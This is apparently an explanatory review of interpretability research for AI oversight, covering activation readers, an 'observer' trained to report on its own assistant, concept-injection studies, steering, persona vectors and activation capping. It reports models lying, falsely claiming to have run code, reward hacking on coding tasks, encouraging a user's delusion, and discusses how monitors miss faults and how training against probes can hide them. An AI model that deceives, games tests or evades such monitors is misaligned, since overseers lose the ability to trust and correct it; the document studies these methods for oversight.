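The autoencoder's descriptions almost never stated a causal link. Among 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour, they explicitly connected the edited feature with the behaviour in only three. They usually mentioned both, but so did the transcript. The cause of an ordinary mistake tends to be visible in the transcript, like the names "max" and "min", so looking for a concept that seems out of place doesn't help.

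The test was hard for the readers in some ways, because the transcript was already a strong guide and every question concerned a cause that could be found by editing the prompt. An overseer would more often want a reader for cases where no prompt edit can isolate the cause, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as negative evidence for those cases too, but they leave open whether the causal links are missing from the activations or current readers fail to report them.

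Bazzani and Mossing obtained a more encouraging result without planting anything. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, to judge when a passage was written, the age of a blogger and the native language of an essay's author. With nearly all of the 32 phrasings of the questions, Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. The activations seem to contain information that the model does not use when asked directly. The reader may also have combined the clues itself, as in the case of the Irish user. The much stronger Opus 4.8 was far more accurate from the text alone, so an overseer with access to such a model would gain less from the descriptions.

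Bazzani and Mossing had less success when they tested whether the reader could identify the cause of Qwen's mistakes. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked by a black square, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the reader's description had to show whether the square was to blame or whether Qwen would have made the same mistake without it. Scores improved early in training, but neither more training nor better readers raised them further. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

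## Experiments in which a model reports on itself

An activation reader has to work out what a sample of the target model's activations means. The target doesn't have to decode its activations, because its own later layers take them as input, so an overseer could question the target instead. But the bank's assistant, having told a customer that a frozen account is open, may tell the bank the same thing. It may also be unable to explain why it said so. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that deployed models lack self-knowledge and observes that nothing in their training selects for it.

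### An observer with the assistant's weights

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* describes an attempt to train Qwen3.6-27B, an open Alibaba model, to report on itself. In a chat transcript, special markers show which turns belong to the user and which to the assistant. The researchers added one marker for questions to a new role, the *observer*, and another for its answers. The observer has the same weights as the assistant, so when it processes a transcript, it computes the activations behind the assistant's replies and can draw on any of them. Its answers never enter the assistant's context. It describes the assistant in the third person, and its training rewards only accuracy, while an assistant's training also rewards replies that users like.

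The first stage of training used about 50,000 worked examples. In half of them, the observer saw a user's message and had to predict something about the coming reply, such as its opening phrase. To make these examples, the researchers sampled five replies from the assistant and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write questions and answers that fitted at least four of them. In the other half, the observer had to describe a reply that the assistant had already given. The researchers had told the assistant to show some trait, such as the tone of a disappointed museum educator, and then deleted the instruction. Haiku's description of the reply served as the correct answer, but in 15% of the hidden-trait examples it mistakenly quotes a different reply from the same batch.

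The second stage used reinforcement learning and let the observer reason in writing first. Some questions were multiple choice, with wrong options that described how four other models had replied, so a general idea of how language models behave was not enough. Others asked how often the assistant would show some behaviour after an edit to the prompt. The researchers made the edit, sampled ten new replies and counted. If $p$ is the observer's prediction and $y$ is the share of replies that show the behaviour (slightly smoothed), the reward is

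$$1 - (p - y)^2.$$

In one case, the assistant had answered a garbled Spanish sentence with a generic greeting in three replies out of ten. After the researchers removed a paragraph about internet access, it did so in two out of ten. A prediction of 20% for the new rate earns a reward of almost 1, and a prediction of 90% earns about 0.5. The reward is adapted from the Brier score, which weather forecasters use. It works here because the researchers can check what the assistant does, though not whether it believed what it said.

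In both stages, the researchers also trained the assistant to keep giving its original replies. Otherwise, the assistant might have changed during training while the observer learned to describe its earlier version.

### Five tests the observer had not trained for

The largest test had 1,500 cases. In each, a user offered an opinion, and the assistant then judged whether an anecdote's author was in the wrong. The observer had to tell whether the assistant would have judged differently without the user's opinion. The researchers knew the answer because they had sampled the assistant's judgements with and without the opinion.

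Another test used 146 cases in which a user announced a harmful purpose before asking a science question. In half of them, the assistant's answer differed from its usual one, and the observer had to identify this as a lie, although such a preface might also simply confuse a model. In 400 further cases, the observer had to tell whether the assistant had lied, for example by claiming to be human or to have run code it hadn't run. For 262 estimation questions, such as how many spots all the world's giraffes have, the observer had to predict whether the assistant's estimates would shift if, for instance, a high number meant a donation to a bad cause. The last test used 40 moments from coding tasks that could not be completed honestly, and the observer had to say whether the assistant's next step was cheating, also called *reward hacking*.

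| Method | Mean AUROC on the five tests |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same kind of training, but the assistant answers for itself | 0.877 |
| Honesty training (general examples of honest answers) | 0.864 |
| External transcript monitor (GLM-5.3, a much larger model) | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |

The observer's lead over honesty training is less general than the table suggests. The honesty-trained model reached 0.884 when it was also instructed to be honest. It still trailed the observer on the estimates, by 0.767 to 0.890, but the two were level on average across the other four tests. The researchers didn't tune the observer's prompt in the same way, which might have improved its scores too.

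The cheating test is too small to be strong evidence. It has only 20 cheating steps and 20 honest ones, so a monitor that ranks a single cheating step below every honest one loses 0.05 in AUROC. The observer scored 0.985, but it could easily have scored 0.93 on a slightly different sample.

The observer did worse when it reasoned before answering. Reinforcement learning raised its score in that mode from 0.719 to 0.823, only about the same as GLM-5.3's 0.822. The researchers suspect that the answer format explains the lower scores. When the observer answers without reasoning, they score the exact probability it gives to "yes", but when it reasons first, it has to state a percentage, which separates the cases less finely. The second stage seems to have contributed little to the best result, since the worked examples alone gave a score of about 0.907.

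In a separate test of 489 multiple-choice questions about replies the assistant had not yet written, an activation oracle got 71% right and the observer got 63%. The oracle's training had included predicting such replies.

Training the observer unexpectedly made the assistant easier for other methods to monitor. The researchers collected new transcripts from the trained assistant and ran every method again. The score for questioning the assistant directly rose most, from 0.776 to 0.892. The activation oracle rose from 0.796 to 0.849, and the external monitor from 0.828 to 0.848. The small gain for the external monitor suggests that the transcripts did not become much more revealing. The assistant may have picked up the observer's skill at reporting, or its activations may have become easier to decode. However, most methods got worse at spotting cheating and false claims.

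### Whether being the model helps

The observer's success might come from its training data rather than its access to the assistant's activations. To test this, the researchers trained two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, on the same questions and answers about Qwen. Without access to the activations, these models scored lower than the observer, averaging 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged access.

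The scores on individual tests make me doubt that interpretation. On the false claims, trained versions of Inkling-Small scored about 0.6, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 from the transcript alone and without special training. An assistant's claim to be a human player based in Singapore is recognizable as a lie without access to its activations. On the lies about science questions, where the assistant's beliefs should matter most, versions of Inkling-Small scored between 0.825 and 0.851, ahead of the observer's 0.814. So a good part of the gap probably comes from outsiders that were bad at reading transcripts. Scores for the same two models before training would help settle this.

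Other comparisons of insiders with outsiders have given mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each learned from data about itself and, in a separate run, from data about the other. The outsider did as well as the insider at predicting either model's behaviour.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* that Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. When they paired Qwen with an OpenAI model, however, they found an advantage for self-prediction. They also found that models can be poor at predicting their own behaviour without training. A misleading addition to a simple maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine out of ten trials, but GPT-5.5 predicted that its answer would stay the same.

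*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test that uses temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model reads a sentence and judges whether the temperature was high or low when a model wrote it. If models had privileged access to this setting, they should judge their own sentences better, but the paper reports that they do not.

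The best evidence for an insider advantage comes from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by Li, Guo and colleagues (2025). They trained models to answer questions about a target model's internals, using the results of standard interpretability methods as the correct answers. In one task, a multiple-choice question came with a hint, and the explaining model had to predict what the target would answer without the hint. After training, Qwen3-8B exactly predicted its own result 83% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B exactly predicted Qwen's result 58% of the time.

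In another task, the explaining model received a direction from Llama 3.1 8B's activations and had to describe the inputs that activate it. On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76, but its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, did about as well, with 77. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64, which rose to 74 when Li and colleagues first fitted a translation from the small model's activations to the large one's.

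Judging by these numbers, much of the advantage seems to come from having similar internal representations, which a closely related model also has and an unrelated one can partly acquire. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a similar finding from tests of models' judgements about language, where similarity between models explained most of the apparent advantage. An overseer might therefore get most of the benefit from a model closely related to the target, without relying on the target itself.

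### Noticing an inserted concept

Researchers can easily check a model's report about its behaviour, but to check a report about an internal state, they have to know what the state is. One way to know is to create the state themselves, which Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls *concept injection*. Researchers steer the model with the direction for a word such as "bread" during a conversation about whether the model can detect such changes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) quotes one version of the prompt, in which the model is told that a researcher will inject a "thought" about some word on half of the trials.

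Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injection before it mentioned the concept, so that it could not have noticed the concept in its own text. The injections did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which is evidence against a general bias toward "yes".

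In a second experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into a reply by Opus 4.1 where it made no sense. When asked, the model called the word an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the concept "bread" into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account evidently depended on its earlier activations and not just on the text. The account was false, since Lindsey had chosen the word. Anyone who can edit a model's activations may therefore be able to make it claim an intention it never had.

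These abilities depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected concept. An overseer would usually have to ask a similarly general question, because it would not know which state to ask about.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment on two of the largest open models, with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 14% of the time. "Apple" made up 75% of its wrong guesses. The wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept, whereas they should have been related if the model could partly make it out. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the model detects that something is odd but not which concept was injected.

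Lederman and Mahowald also asked the model questions whose answer was clearly no. At many layers, the injected model was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. At some layers, though, it reported its own injections more often than it gave these false answers, so they think a real effect remains there.

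In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models can distinguish a thought injected into their activations from an unusual prompt. When told that they were obsessed with some concept, with their activations left unchanged, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought. When asked to choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly chose "neither". The models may therefore be sensitive to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues add that even reliable detection could come from a simple rule, such as reporting tampering whenever an activation is unusually large. Such a rule might be useful to an overseer, but it would not explain what had gone wrong.

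Another positive finding largely disappeared under a second control. In earlier experiments, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's own activations. After seeing some labelled examples, the model could label new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the words' initial representations, before any layer had processed them, and these did at least as well as the model. The labels had tracked ordinary properties of the text. When they instead based the labels on activation directions that tracked no such property, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

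Other results are harder to explain as a general sense that something is odd. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports that three small open models did better than the 10% expected from guessing at identifying which of ten tokens had received an injection. Injecting random directions of the same size did not produce this result, and neither did writing the concept into the text.

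Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters usually denied that a concept had been injected, even though its middle layers showed clear signs that it had detected one. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its guesses among nine concepts then carried 1.05 bits of information about the right one, out of a possible 3.17 if all nine were equally likely. Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting a concept makes the model more likely to guess it, whether or not the model recognises it. The denials are still a reason to read a model's activations as well as ask it questions.

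*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten open models could control readings of their own activations, which is a different ability from noticing a state. Seven had no control, and the other three showed small effects.

### An observer that shares the model's faults

Shared weights help an overseer most when the assistant represents the truth but says something else. Suppose the bank's assistant has instead misread the record and represents the account as open. The observer has the same weights, so it may misread the record too and report that the reply was correct. An instruction planted in a document could also mislead both. Even a less capable outside monitor might catch both errors because it processes text differently.

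Overlapping errors also reduce the value of a second monitor. Suppose an outside monitor misses 20% of false replies and an observer misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both miss only 2%. If the observer misses only replies that the outside monitor also misses, both miss 10%, the same as the observer alone, so the outside monitor adds nothing. The amount of overlap can't be determined from the two monitors' separate AUROCs.

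Independence is a matter of degree. The activation oracle in the Qwen comparison was a modified copy of Qwen3.6-27B, and natural language autoencoders also start as copies of their targets. Models that share weights can still behave differently. In one conversation, the assistant claimed to have run code and repeated the claim when the user questioned it, while the observer correctly reported that no code had run. Giving the observer a separate role also worked better than training the assistant to report on itself.

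The objection is most serious for a model that behaves well whenever it might be under test. The observer learns from samples of the assistant's behaviour, so if every sample is good, an observer that has detected a hidden aim earns the same reward as one that simply predicts good behaviour, much like the honest agent and the evaluation simulator in the weather example. The researchers did not test their observer on models with hidden objectives. They consider it plausible that misalignment in the assistant would spread to the observer, since training the observer had already changed the assistant. They therefore advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, which could teach it to evade the observer.

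## Experiments that change internal states while a model runs

An overseer can get claims about a model's internal states from probes, activation readers and self-reports. To test whether the model uses one of these states, researchers change it partway through the computation and let the model continue. An overseer could use the same edits to correct a model. The edits don't change the weights, and they last only as long as the overseer keeps making them.

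### Adding a direction or taking one out

Besides steering, which turns $h$ into $h + \alpha v$, an overseer can remove an activation's component along a direction. For the toy activation $h = (2, 1)$, which scores 2 along the frozen-account direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, this gives

$$h - (h \cdot v)\,v = (2, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6),$$

and the new score is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. Steering with $\alpha = -2$ has the same effect, but only because $h$ happened to score exactly 2. An activation of $(1, -0.5)$ scores 0.2. Removal subtracts $0.2v$ and again leaves a score of zero, whereas steering at $-2$ pushes the score down to $-1.8$, which may be further than the model ever goes for an open account.

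A score of zero means only that the activation has nothing left along $v$. Suppose activations had a third number that also tracked the freeze, with $h = (2, 1, 1.5)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Removal leaves $(0.8, -0.6, 1.5)$. The old probe's score is zero, but a later layer can still get the account's status from the third number. Even if removal changes the model's behaviour, the concept may have had more than one dimension. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) notes that a method that succeeds by removing one direction cannot distinguish a one-dimensional mechanism from an eight-dimensional one.

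The model may also restore what the overseer removed, for instance by copying the status from the account record again. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model along a probe's direction at a single layer. The effect faded within a few layers and the model's behaviour did not change, which the paper attributes to self-repair by later layers. When a range of layers was steered, the effect lasted to the output.

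### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a description and the description back into an activation. This lets researchers choose a direction by editing the description. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the description of its activation already mentioned a rabbit.

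The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They turned the original and edited descriptions into activations and took the difference, $\Delta$. They then added $\Delta$ to the model's real activation, at the line break only, after scaling it to a fraction $\alpha$ of that activation's length:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

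At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is evidence that the state at the line break helps cause a word the model writes several tokens later. The loss of "rabbit" alone would be weak evidence, because a large change to the state in almost any direction might spoil a rhyme. The appearance of "mouse" is more specific evidence, but the edited description mentioned mice repeatedly, so the change might simply have made "mouse" more likely in any sentence.

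A second edit avoids that objection. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the activation at a single token of the instructions. This made odd answers more common, with a larger effect than adding a random vector. The edit did not introduce a word for an odd number, so it seems to have changed something that affects the model's choice before it picks a number. However, Opus's choices shifted with small details of the prompt, and the behaviour did not appear to replicate on the public version of the model.

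Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest three reasons why the rhyme edit often failed. The plan may have mattered most at a different layer from the one they edited, it may have been spread over several tokens, or the reconstructed activations may have been too inaccurate. A further test, in which they replaced the activation outright with one rebuilt from the edited description, gives some support to the first reason. The replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where earlier work had located the layer that held the plan. The two models differ in much besides the choice of layer, so the comparison can't isolate the layer's effect. The words "grab it" also stayed in the prompt, so the model could still attend to them and rhyme with them.

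In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) tested similar edits at hundreds of points in the written reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model. At a paragraph break, the description of the model's activation usually ends by predicting what comes next. Vitenko replaced this prediction with either an expression of doubt ("Wait, let me double-check that") or a plain continuation of the solution, then applied the resulting push once, at a quarter of the activation's length.

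| Added at the paragraph break | Next paragraph opens with doubt, where the model had originally continued | Next paragraph opens with doubt, where the model had originally written "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit towards doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit towards continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit shifted the model in the direction its wording implied, and the random vector had a much smaller effect. The edit towards continuing still left most of the doubts in place. A stronger edit would remove more of them, but Vitenko kept it weak because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt. An overseer faces the same trade-off, because an edit strong enough to be reliable may no longer show that the state's supposed meaning contributed to the result.

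### Persona vectors

An overseer will often care less about one rhyme than about a lasting trait, such as a tendency to flatter users. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions for traits of character. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the recipe. Researchers write one instruction that brings out a trait and another that suppresses it, then ask the model the same questions under both. For the trait "evil", one question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, and a suitably evil answer is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. A judge model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard those that fail. They average the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers and subtract:

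$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

An overseer can monitor the trait by projecting new activations onto this vector, as with any probe. Chen, Arditi and colleagues used these projections to detect character changes after fine-tuning. The overseer can also adjust the trait by adding or subtracting a multiple of the vector.

How far a trait moves depends on the trait and the model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits on Qwen3-8B and on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, using a judge that scored each trait from 0 to 100. At the highest strength, general traits such as sarcasm rose by an average of 21 points in Qwen and 11 in gpt-oss. Traits of a good agent, such as resourcefulness, rose by only 4 and 2 points, but they had little room to rise because both models already showed them strongly. Exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy moved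 the most.

These averages include every layer tested, so steering at the best layer would do better. They also come only from adding traits, while an overseer would usually want to subtract them. *PERSONA* (2026) covers a range from subtracting a vector to adding twice that vector, and three judge models from different companies all rated the traits as steadily stronger across that range.

The recipe fails when a model doesn't produce the trait. The OpenAI model refused to write evil answers, so there was nothing to average. Zeng and colleagues instead used a vector from a fine-tuned copy of the model, and it brought out the trait in the original. An overseer relying only on the standard recipe might have concluded that the model had no such direction to monitor.

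Changing a model's character can also change its abilities. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) induced personality traits in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every trait raised the models' scores for following instructions by 11% to 15% but lowered their scores on a set of hard reasoning tasks, and low extraversion lowered those by 39.5%. They adjusted individual neurons, so their results may not carry over exactly to methods that add a vector.

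### Intervening only when a reading is abnormal

Constant steering pushes a model even when nothing is wrong. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried a gentler method called *activation capping*. They had models play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and recorded their activations. They then subtracted the average activation across these roles from the average when the models acted as their usual helpful assistant. The resulting direction measures how closely a model is keeping to that assistant character.

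Models stayed near the assistant end of this axis when they helped with code, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even though users weren't trying to manipulate them. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B ended up encouraging a user's delusion that the two of them were uncovering a new kind of mind.

Capping sets a minimum, $\tau$, for the score along the axis and makes up any shortfall:

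$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Suppose the toy direction $v$ were the assistant axis and $\tau$ were 3. The activation $(2, 1)$ scores 2, so the rule adds one unit of $v$ and produces $(2.6, 1.8)$, which scores 3. The rule would leave an activation that scored 4 unchanged.

Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of scores across their recordings, which is about the average score of the ordinary assistant. They tested the method on prompts that told a model to adopt a harmful character, which had succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. When they used capping in a replay of the conversation about the new kind of mind, Qwen did not reinforce the delusion.

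This is among the best results for adjusting a model as it runs, but there are two reasons to expect less in practice. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold by comparing many settings on these same tests, so the best setting probably looks slightly better than it is. Their maths test, GSM8K, also consists of grade-school problems, which can hide a loss of ability. Vitenko averaged the edits towards continuing into one direction and added it at every paragraph break after a short delay. This shortened Qwen3-1.7B's output on GSM8K by 46% and lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point, but on competition problems accuracy fell by seven points.

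Other methods use one direction to decide when to steer and a different one to steer with. *GAPS* (2026) describes two of them. CAST steers only if the activation aligns with a chosen condition, and DSAS adjusts the strength of steering according to a probe's output.

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, used a gate of this kind to correct an agent that asked needless questions. For example, a user might say "ship the draft addressed to Sam", and the agent would ask which draft, even though there was only one. They trained one probe to detect whether the request was ambiguous and another to detect whether the agent was about to ask a question. They intervened only when the first probe indicated a clear request and the second indicated a coming question. To intervene, they shifted the activation at the prompt's last token along the second probe's direction,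 past the value typical of cases where the agent acted instead of asking.

In three runs of 200 episodes with Qwen2.5-3B, failures fell from 91 to 24, from 86 to 17 and from 95 to 16. The agent still asked all but two to four of its about 93 legitimate questions. An instruction not to ask unnecessary questions increased the number of times a simulated supervisor had to step in, from 67 to 80 in the first run.

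The task was deliberately small, with three items in the workspace and a one-line reply, and the researchers knew which requests were ambiguous. Overseers would seldom have such clear labels in practice. The comparison with the instruction is still useful, because prompting is easier than steering and often works well. Vitenko found that, on easy maths problems, asking the model to be concise cut its token use by 37%, compared with 43% for steering.

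### Closing the loop

A gate that opens once per reply makes a single decision. In a *closed loop*, the overseer reads the model's state, decides whether to act, adjusts the state and then reads the next one, which already reflects the adjustment. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) describes such a controller. It sets a target $s^*$ for the score along a direction and, at each token $t$, compares the target with the actual score $\hat{s}_t$. It keeps a running average of the shortfall,

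$$\bar{e}_t = (1 - \beta)\,\bar{e}_{t-1} + \beta\,(s^* - \hat{s}_t),$$

and steers with a probability that rises when the model lags behind the target. The value of $\beta$ determines how quickly the controller forgets. If $\beta = 0.5$, a single token that falls short by 2 raises the average to 1, and it then decays to 0.5 and 0.25 if the next two tokens are on target. Three tokens in a row that fall short by 2 raise it to 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The controller therefore reacts more to a sustained drift than to a momentary dip.

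A system that reads a model's internal states to decide when to change them can fail because the readings are wrong. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes trying to correct a model's answers to medical questions. Constant steering corrected 39 of 300 answers but made 63 correct ones wrong. The researchers then steered only when a probe estimated that the model was probably wrong. This removed most of the harm but did not reliably improve accuracy. They had trained the probe only on the last token of a text, and it classified the model as probably wrong on 93% of the earlier tokens, so the steering was on almost constantly.

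A fairly accurate reading of a model's internal state may still not be enough to decide well when to steer it. When Vitenko's model double-checked its work, some checks corrected a wrong answer and others only added length. A probe predicted which paragraphs would begin a useful check with an AUROC of 0.84, but neither of two attempts to preserve the useful checks balanced accuracy and length better than steering at every paragraph break.

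A layer where a probe works well may be the wrong place to intervene. In Zavattari and colleagues' experiments, the probe could predict a coming question well before the layer at which changing the activation made a difference. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, their edit turned 0% of questions into actions at layer 20, 23% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 28. The best layer ranged from 55% to 81% of the way through the five models they studied, so an overseer could not reuse one model's setting on another.

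Steering with a probe may work poorly partly because of the direction the probe learns. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) finds that probes pick up directions that predict a concept but have little effect on what the model does next. Restricting probes to directions with a large downstream effect made steering work much better, and lowered the probes' median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

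A state can also be spread over many tokens. Suppose ten tokens of the bank's record each carry the freeze with a score of 2, and a later step averages them. An overseer who removes the concept from one token lowers the average to 1.8, which is still above the threshold of 1.5. Editing all ten would work, but the overseer would have to find them, and each extra edit could disturb something else. A state can be spread over several layers too. Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, and chose 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80.

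A system can have faults in how it reads a model's internal states and in how it adjusts them, and fixing one does not fix the other. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) describes a small synthetic system with both faults, either of which would have been enough to make it fail. Its detector gave reversed readings on new data, and its steering direction was too weak to change the outcome even when applied at the right place.

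If an overseer uses the same probe to guide an adjustment and to check the result, the check can also show success when the adjustment has failed, as the bank's lie detector did. The check has to use something the overseer did not adjust, such as the model's reply.

### Side effects on other behaviour

Removing the freeze in the toy example also weakened the unrelated concept stored along $(1, 0)$. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how common such side effects are. They listed 67 behaviours, from conciseness to refusal, and steered three open models towards each behaviour that had a working direction. A judge model then scored the output for all 67 behaviours.

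Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while random directions moved the scores by less than 0.01. Much of the damage followed one pattern, in which the model became either more elaborate or more terse across many behaviours at once.

The angles between directions predict the side effects of steering poorly. In the toy example, the two directions have a dot product of 0.6, which suggests some interference. But the dot product is the same whichever of the two is steered, while the side effects often differ. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite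 signs. Measures of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Low similarity to the direction for refusing harmful requests was no evidence that steering would leave refusals unchanged.

Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how the effect of steering would spread through the later layers. Using only recordings of the unsteered model, they correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68% to 78% of cases. Their method could help an overseer choose what to test before steering, but it would still get the direction of about one in four major effects wrong.

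### Whether the label is right

Intervention can show that a state has no influence on behaviour, even if it is easy to read. In four of the five models that Zavattari and colleagues studied, the agent's activations correctly encoded that a request was clear even as it asked a needless question. An overseer with only that reading might have tried to improve the agent's grasp of ambiguity. But pushing this state further towards "clear" in Qwen and Google's gemma-2-2b eliminated at most one question in about 75, so the decision to ask did not depend on it. In the fifth model, Microsoft's Phi-4, needless questions did coincide with a weaker internal signal that the request was clear, so the same fault may need a different fix in different models.

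When an intervention works, it shows that the direction affects behaviour, but researchers may still have misnamed the direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says that steering finds a "control handle", and that it is a further claim that the model represents the named concept. That claim needs more evidence, for example that the direction works in new settings and changes only what its name implies.

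The toy example shows that an edit can change behaviour as intended without revealing what the edited direction represents. The assistant says "open" because $h = (2, 1)$ has a positive score, 1, along $u = (0.8, -0.6)$. Subtracting 2 from the first number of $h$ lowers that score to $-0.6$, and adding 3 to the second lowers it to $-0.8$. Either edit stops the assistant saying "open", although the two directions are at right angles and could represent different things. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, in general, when researchers steer a single layer, infinitely many directions have equivalent effects on behaviour.

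Persona vectors have the same ambiguity. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them at intervals during the training of OLMo-3, an open model. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those from the end of pretraining. They still steered the finished model towards the same traits, though less strongly than later ones. Lu and colleagues' axis also does not quite measure harmfulness. The angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers.

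Zavattari and colleagues repeated their experiment on gemma-2-2b, using as a control a "style" direction built from activations recorded when the agent had instructions either always or never to ask questions. They expected steering along it to have little effect. At the milder of their two strengths, it turned all 76 needless questions into actions, while the direction trained to predict the agent's decision turned only 9. With the gate in place, steering along the style direction reduced the simulated supervisor's workload by 89%, compared with 63% for the decision direction. The two directions overlap considerably in this model, so the researchers could not tell whether they had changed the agent's decision or only the form of its reply.

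## Experiments that train a model on readings of its internal states

Steering works only while someone applies it. The bank would rather train its assistant once to base replies on the account record. Ordinary training can't target this directly, because its loss function depends on outputs, so it could not favour the maze agent that sought doors over the one that sought red things. If developers could tell the two agents apart by their activations, they could add that reading to the loss function, and training would then favour the agent whose internal structure matches what they intended.

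Training a model against a probe's reading of a fault may change the reading without removing the fault, if that is the easiest way to lower the loss. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less accurate once people use it as a target. Developers could end up with a model that still has the fault and a probe that can no longer detect it.

### The dispute over whether to do it

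In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire set out a plan for this kind of training, which it calls *intentional design*, in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Goodfire describes current training as guess and check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and start again, and find out only afterwards what the model has learned. Goodfire wants to see what each piece of data would teach a model and choose which of those lessons the model keeps.

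Goodfire gives the example of a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts teaches a model both maths and pirate speech. Each training step computes a *gradient*, which indicates how to change the model to reduce its error. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to split this change into labelled features. Some related to pirates, and others were incidental, such as a feature for transitional phrases beginning with "So". A developer could keep the part of the change that improves maths and remove the part that teaches pirate speech. Eventually, a language model with a written constitution might make this choice for every piece of data, so that one AI system oversees what another learns.

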